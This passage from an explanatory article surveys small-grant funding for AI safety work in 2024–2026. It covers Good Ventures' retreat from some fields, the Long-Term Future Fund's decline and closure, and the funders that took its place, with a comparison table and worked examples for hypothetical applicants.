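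Muehlhauser's account, published a week later, falls between the two. He wrote that Good Ventures did avoid funding some conservative advocacy, but he thought Habryka had greatly exaggerated the limits. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended this advocacy to other donors, who had millions of dollars available for it but too few promising projects to fund.

One reader suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent regranter and let it choose the projects. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded him that critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible. Many people in San Francisco had already blamed him and Tuna for backing Chesa Boudin, the city's district attorney, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. In 2019 he and Tuna had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

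If Moskovitz was right, giving the money to the LTFF would not have protected Good Ventures from criticism either. A small fund could take over the abandoned fields, but it would probably need money from other donors.

Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025. It was again willing to consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. For the time being, it would judge work in these areas, except digital minds, case by case. The announcement did not mention animals or Lightcone. In 2026 Moskovitz also began giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant process.

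### First grants with no obvious successor

Between June 2024 and October 2025, someone who won a small grant to study digital minds could not expect Good Ventures to pay for the next stage. The LTFF could rarely pay for it instead, because an organisation that needed $500,000 a year would have cost as much as about 12 average LTFF grants.

This made a first grant in such a field less valuable as a test, because part of the point of testing a new project is that a larger funder can expand it if it works. On the other hand, Good Ventures' departure left more good projects unfunded, so a small donor could find better ones to support. Berger expected this and told other donors that their opportunities would look stronger. Which effect matters more depends on whether a project can do useful work on a small budget, which is often true of a single research paper but usually not of an organisation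 with salaries to pay.

Open Philanthropy tried to find other donors for work that Good Ventures would not fund. Muehlhauser said it advised more than 20 other donors on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the previous year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Each donor turned down most of its recommendations, but often at least one of them would fund a project it recommended. Habryka guessed that most projects Good Ventures would not fund still got no funding, but said he would not be very surprised if 60% found it.

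Other funders sometimes stepped in. The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the funding gap at Wild Animal Initiative, an animal welfare organisation, through 2026. Eleos AI raised money for its work on AI consciousness, though some of that money may have come after the reversal. Regrantors on Manifund supported Lightcone.

Manifund was less exposed to these decisions. Chen wrote in November 2024 that it had never received money from Open Philanthropy. He thought this was because Manifund was at first too new and hard to assess, and Open Philanthropy later saw it as a risk to its own reputation. Manifund's regrantors could support fields that Good Ventures avoided, but a grantee who needed more money than they could give faced the same difficulty as an LTFF grantee.

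### The LTFF's decline

The LTFF's giving fell sharply soon afterwards. Manifund puts it at around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. The public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million.

The earlier figure is uncertain, since it is about half of the $12 million that Zhang reported for 2022. The public database is also incomplete because some grantees ask the fund not to publish their grants. If about one in six did so in 2025, as in 2022 and early 2023, the true number of grants would be about 24, still far below 100.

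EA Funds also adds some grants to the database late. In the second half of October 2026 it added seven from the first quarter of that year, which raised the 2026 total from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. EA Funds' payout chart showed $1.52 million for 2026. The 2025 total may therefore rise too, but it would have to at least quadruple to match the earlier level.

The timing does not prove that the loss of Open Philanthropy's support caused the 2025 fall in grants to individuals. The fund's pause that year and its later priority for registered charities could have reduced the number of these grants on their own. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives other possible causes: the managers had work they considered more valuable, other funders had begun making many small grants, and unusual grants created legal difficulties for CEA, which by then housed EA Funds.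 However, the announcement gave these as reasons for closing the fund in August 2026 and did not use them to explain the fall in 2025.

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed, enough for three years of grants at the 2025 rate, which suggests that a lack of donations was not its main problem by then. Some of that money may have arrived in 2026, so the managers may have had less to spend a year earlier. Yearly figures for donations and applications would help to identify the main problem, but the fund's last detailed payout report covers grants only up to March 2024.

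## Where applicants go now that the Long-Term Future Fund has closed

The LTFF closed in August 2026 because its managers no longer wanted to run it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned. EA Funds therefore started a separate fund, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head.

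### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh, speaking only for himself, pointed out that the LTFF had few rivals when it began in 2017. By 2026 other funders were making many grants for technical research, career changes and policy work.

Small grants also need steady administrative effort, and the managers had come to think their other projects did more good. Habryka, for example, was setting up Lightcone Commons. Parikh still preferred part-time managers, because he doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop views as deep as those of people working in the field.

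Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics, took up a disproportionate amount of time at CEA and exposed it to legal and reputational risk. He had begun limiting himself to grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. He called this a personal preference rather than a problem for TAIF. However, TAIF is also part of CEA and funds individuals, so it will depend on the better procedures that CEA is working on.

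According to Manifund's funder bulletin of 1 November 2026, about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million was going to TAIF and the other $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Parikh and Habryka are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons, so two people whom LTFF donors trusted still influence how their money is spent. Lightcone also imported almost all of the LTFF's pending applications, with the applicants' consent.

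TAIF's share would pay for about 20 grants at the LTFF's average of just over $40,000 each. TAIF hopes to raise several times as much.

### Coefficient hands its career grants to BlueDot

BlueDot Impact has become a much larger source of small grants. It started in 2022 as a training organisation and made almost all of its grants in 2026. As of late November 2026, the totals in BlueDot's *Grants* came to about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants. That is more grants than the LTFF made in nine years, for about a third of the money. Most of them (1,359) were Rapid Grants, which averaged about $3,200.

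In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications to its career programme jointly with BlueDot, but still made the final decisions. On 4 September it handed the whole programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Five days later Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Tailwind's grants start at $200,000, which is the most BlueDot will give. The two funders now publish the boundary between small and large grants, which applicants once had to infer from custom and scattered remarks.

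On 1 November Coefficient had open calls for training programmes, events and similar work, and its smallest public AI grant was $12,000. But it now refers individuals to BlueDot if they want to change careers.

These applicants now get faster answers. BlueDot takes about two weeks to decide on a Career Transition Grant, while Coefficient aimed to decide within six. But BlueDot's rules are narrower. It generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD, and it cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

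Some of the people Coefficient cited as successes might not qualify today. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree in machine learning, then helped write a widely used test of whether AI models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. She later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. BlueDot would have to make an exception to fund her degree. Robi Rahman's part-time study would not qualify for a Career Transition Grant either, though a Rapid Grant could cover some of it.

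### What each funder offers

The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, BlueDot's pages from late November and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on Project Tailwind.

| Funder | Amount | Decision time | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | People doing or exploring AI safety or biosecurity work |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week | Anyone who posts a public proposal |
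| TAIF | Typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Individuals, new organisations, and existing ones with new projects |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Individuals moving into the field full-time |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | New projects and organisations |
| BlueDot Media Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | Journalists, writers and creators |
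| Manifund regrants | Up to $500,000 | Days, once a regrantor agrees | Anyone who posts a public proposal |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply within 21 days | Individuals and early-stage organisations in any country |
| SFF Speculation Grants | Not published | No fixed time | Mostly organisations |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed range | At the end of each round | Individuals, charities and companies |
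| Coefficient's Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200 million | No fixed time, and some applicants get no reply | Founders of AI safety organisations |

Two of these funders are new and small. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, has run the Falcon Fund since April 2026. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September and committed €50 million over three to seven years.

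In Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and indicate how much each should receive before the next becomes a better use of money (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Donors can fund projects directly or rank the evaluators in the same way. When two donors support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose a donor with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $5 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second donor then pays the last $50,000 alone.

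Donors can also let chosen people, called direct grantors, fund projects between rounds. The next round repays them first. If a direct grantor gives a project $20,000 and the round then awards it $80,000, the grantor gets $20,000 back and the project receives the other $60,000.

SFF's Speculation Grants also provide money between rounds. About 40 people can each approve grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The application form also enters the applicant in SFF's next main round, and receiving a Speculation Grant guarantees that the application is eligible. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.

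### Three invented applicants

A student who needs $10,000 for computing should start with a BlueDot Rapid Grant. The form takes about 15 minutes, and *Rapid Grants* lists computing among the costs BlueDot covers. Because $10,000 is about three times the average grant, the student should explain why a smaller experiment would not be enough. BlueDot also favours people who have taken its courses or are already active in the field.

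The student could apply at the same time for one of Leo Gao's alignment grants, which are exactly $10,000 each. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* (2026) reported in July that Gao had made ten of them, was accepting applications at any time and wanted unusual, ambitious ideas. TAIF is a reasonable fallback, but it is slow for a sum this small.

The student's country could rule out some of these options. BlueDot cannot pay someone in India, and Habryka warned that sending grants there was nearly impossible. A reader in India suggested that Lightcone buy research under a contract instead of making a charitable grant, and Habryka promised to look into it. A student there should ask whether a funder can pay them before writing a long proposal.

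For a researcher who wants $80,000 for a year of independent work, a Career Transition Grant is the best first application if the year is a move into AI safety. These grants averaged about $63,000 by late November, so the request is not unusual. However, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* rules out keeping even a part-time job, and a researcher who finds a full-time role must return the unspent money. Someone already established in the field may not count as making a transition, so TAIF is the better main application for them.

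Either way, the researcher should apply to TAIF and the GTR fund without waiting for BlueDot, and post a proposal on Manifund. The Falcon Fund might answer that proposal within a week, but its $500,000 budget would cover only six grants of this size. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, so the same proposal may reach its evaluators. The second Lightcone round was due to stop taking applications three weeks before its planned close in mid-December 2026, so a December applicant would probably have to wait for the third.

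The main danger is that the researcher's savings run out because every funder replies slowly or says no. It may help to ask for six months' funding first and apply for the rest once there are results.

A founder who needs $600,000 has fewer choices. That is three times BlueDot's limit, twice TAIF's usual maximum and more than Manifund's largest grants. The request fits Project Tailwind, which offers new founders $200,000 to $2 million for their first 9 to 18 months, even if they haven't set up a legal entity.

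Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission to Tailwind, and it automatically discards those that its systems identify as AI-generated, so a founder who drafted a pitch with a chatbot might never learn why it got no reply. Coefficient also expects to fund companies only if they are public benefit corporations, which have a legal commitment to a social purpose.

The founder should therefore apply to SFF, Lightcone Commons and the GTR fund at the same time as Tailwind. If the project cannot wait, a BlueDot Seed Grant could pay for the first few months. Founders in BlueDot's Incubator Week can receive up to $200,000 within two weeks if BlueDot backs their pitch. BlueDot also introduces grantees to Coefficient and to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. But the founder should not hire a team on the first $200,000 in the hope that the other $400,000 will follow.

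### Delays, long odds and a disputed round

By 1 November 2026, nearly three months after its launch, TAIF had not published any grants. It may have made some, since EA Funds' database did not yet cover the third quarter for any of its funds. TAIF has promised its first quarterly report by the end of the year. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how quickly it decides or what share of applicants it funds.

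Lightcone Commons had expected to announce its first results around 23 October, but it had not published them by 1 November either. Grant decisions do seem to have been made, because the forecasting company Manifold Markets announced that day that it would receive $275,000 from the round. Lightcone expected the round's grants to total about $45 million, roughly twice its original estimate.

Many people wanted small grants from grantmaking.ai, a public funding site that Manifund houses, but few got them. Its first round closed in July 2026 and gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or 6%. In the LTFF's busiest year, 30% of applicants succeeded, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because grantmaking.ai had a fixed sum to spend and a short application window.

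Applications to SFF's main round closed on 22 April 2026, but it did not announce recommendations until 30 September. By mid-October it had recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, compared with its original estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of the people who evaluated the applications, says that the software was full of bugs, the form was so long that the evaluator probably never read a whole application, and the work took far more than the promised 30 hours. Someone at SFF replied that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, and that Speculation Grants had already paid out more than $8 million in April and May. The evaluator still thought SFF's grants probably achieved over half of what a better process could with the same money, and hoped its donors would move to Habryka's platform if that worked better.

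Advocacy caused a more serious dispute. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, did not want to support people who spread calls for violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, these opinions were not binding but helped SFC decide which grants to object to.

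SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted on 9 September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth because of his public statements. Support from evaluators therefore doesn't guarantee that an applicant to SFF will receive a grant.

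Neither donors nor evaluators on Lightcone Commons can block someone else's grant. Habryka can refuse to process a payment through Lightcone's charity or company, but the donor can then pay the project directly.

### How independent the new funders are

Applicants can now apply to many more funders than in 2023, but much of the money still comes from the same people. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, about 36% of the $71 million BlueDot said in September 2026 that it had raised in total. Coefficient has since also supported the transfer of the career programme. If Coefficient changed direction when the grant ended, BlueDot might have to cut back as the LTFF did.

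Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also provided $29.03 million (46%) of SFF's main round. In July Habryka expected him to give about $5 million of the roughly $24 million then tentatively promised to Lightcone's first round. Jaan Tallinn gave the rest of SFF's main round and had conditionally offered Lightcone $10 million, so SFF and Lightcone would both suffer if either man lost interest.

However, applicants can still get an independent judgement where the money is not independent. BlueDot has made its own decisions on career grants since September, although Coefficient helps fund them. At SFF and Lightcone, Moskovitz hears from evaluators who do not work for Coefficient. One of Lightcone's evaluators is Habryka, whose organisation had lost access to Good Ventures' money by 2024. A founder whom Coefficient turns down could still persuade one of these evaluators.

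The GTR fund looks like the clearest choice for someone who wants to avoid Moskovitz's money altogether, because Beckers pays for it. Manifund's regrantors and TAIF also have donors besides Moskovitz, but their budgets are much smaller than Coefficient's.

### What is scarcest now

EA Funds argues that organisations will soon be scarcer than money. When it launched TAIF, it cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Spending that much requires organisations that can hire people and run projects, and these take time to build. EA Funds thinks more people would found them if they could count on early money instead of months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens.

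Coefficient Giving agrees about founders. Its *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". Its earlier *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. Both organisations have an interest in saying this, since EA Funds was raising money for TAIF and Coefficient was looking for applicants. But Coefficient has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to spend its own money well.

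The results from grantmaking.ai suggest that small projects were still short of money in the summer of 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications, almost three times as many as it funded. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost roughly $2.8 million, or $1.8 million more than it had. An endorsement may be weaker than a recommendation to fund, and some of these projects may have found money elsewhere. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so the field had enough money to pay for all of them, but that money had not reached the people making $30,000 grants.

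Coefficient says a lack of staff limits its work, but Parikh doubts that the field's greatest need is more hours of evaluation. He would rather people got better at noticing important ideas that others have overlooked, and at acting on them quickly. He thinks full-time grantmakers are poorly placed to develop that skill.

EA Funds expects TAIF's full-time staff to answer applicants more reliably than the LTFF's part-time managers did, and plans to report TAIF's response times. Those figures will show whether it has fixed the delays, but it will take years to judge its choice of projects. TAIF will not rely entirely on full-time grantmakers working alone, since Parikh is advising the fund and Lundin also evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons.
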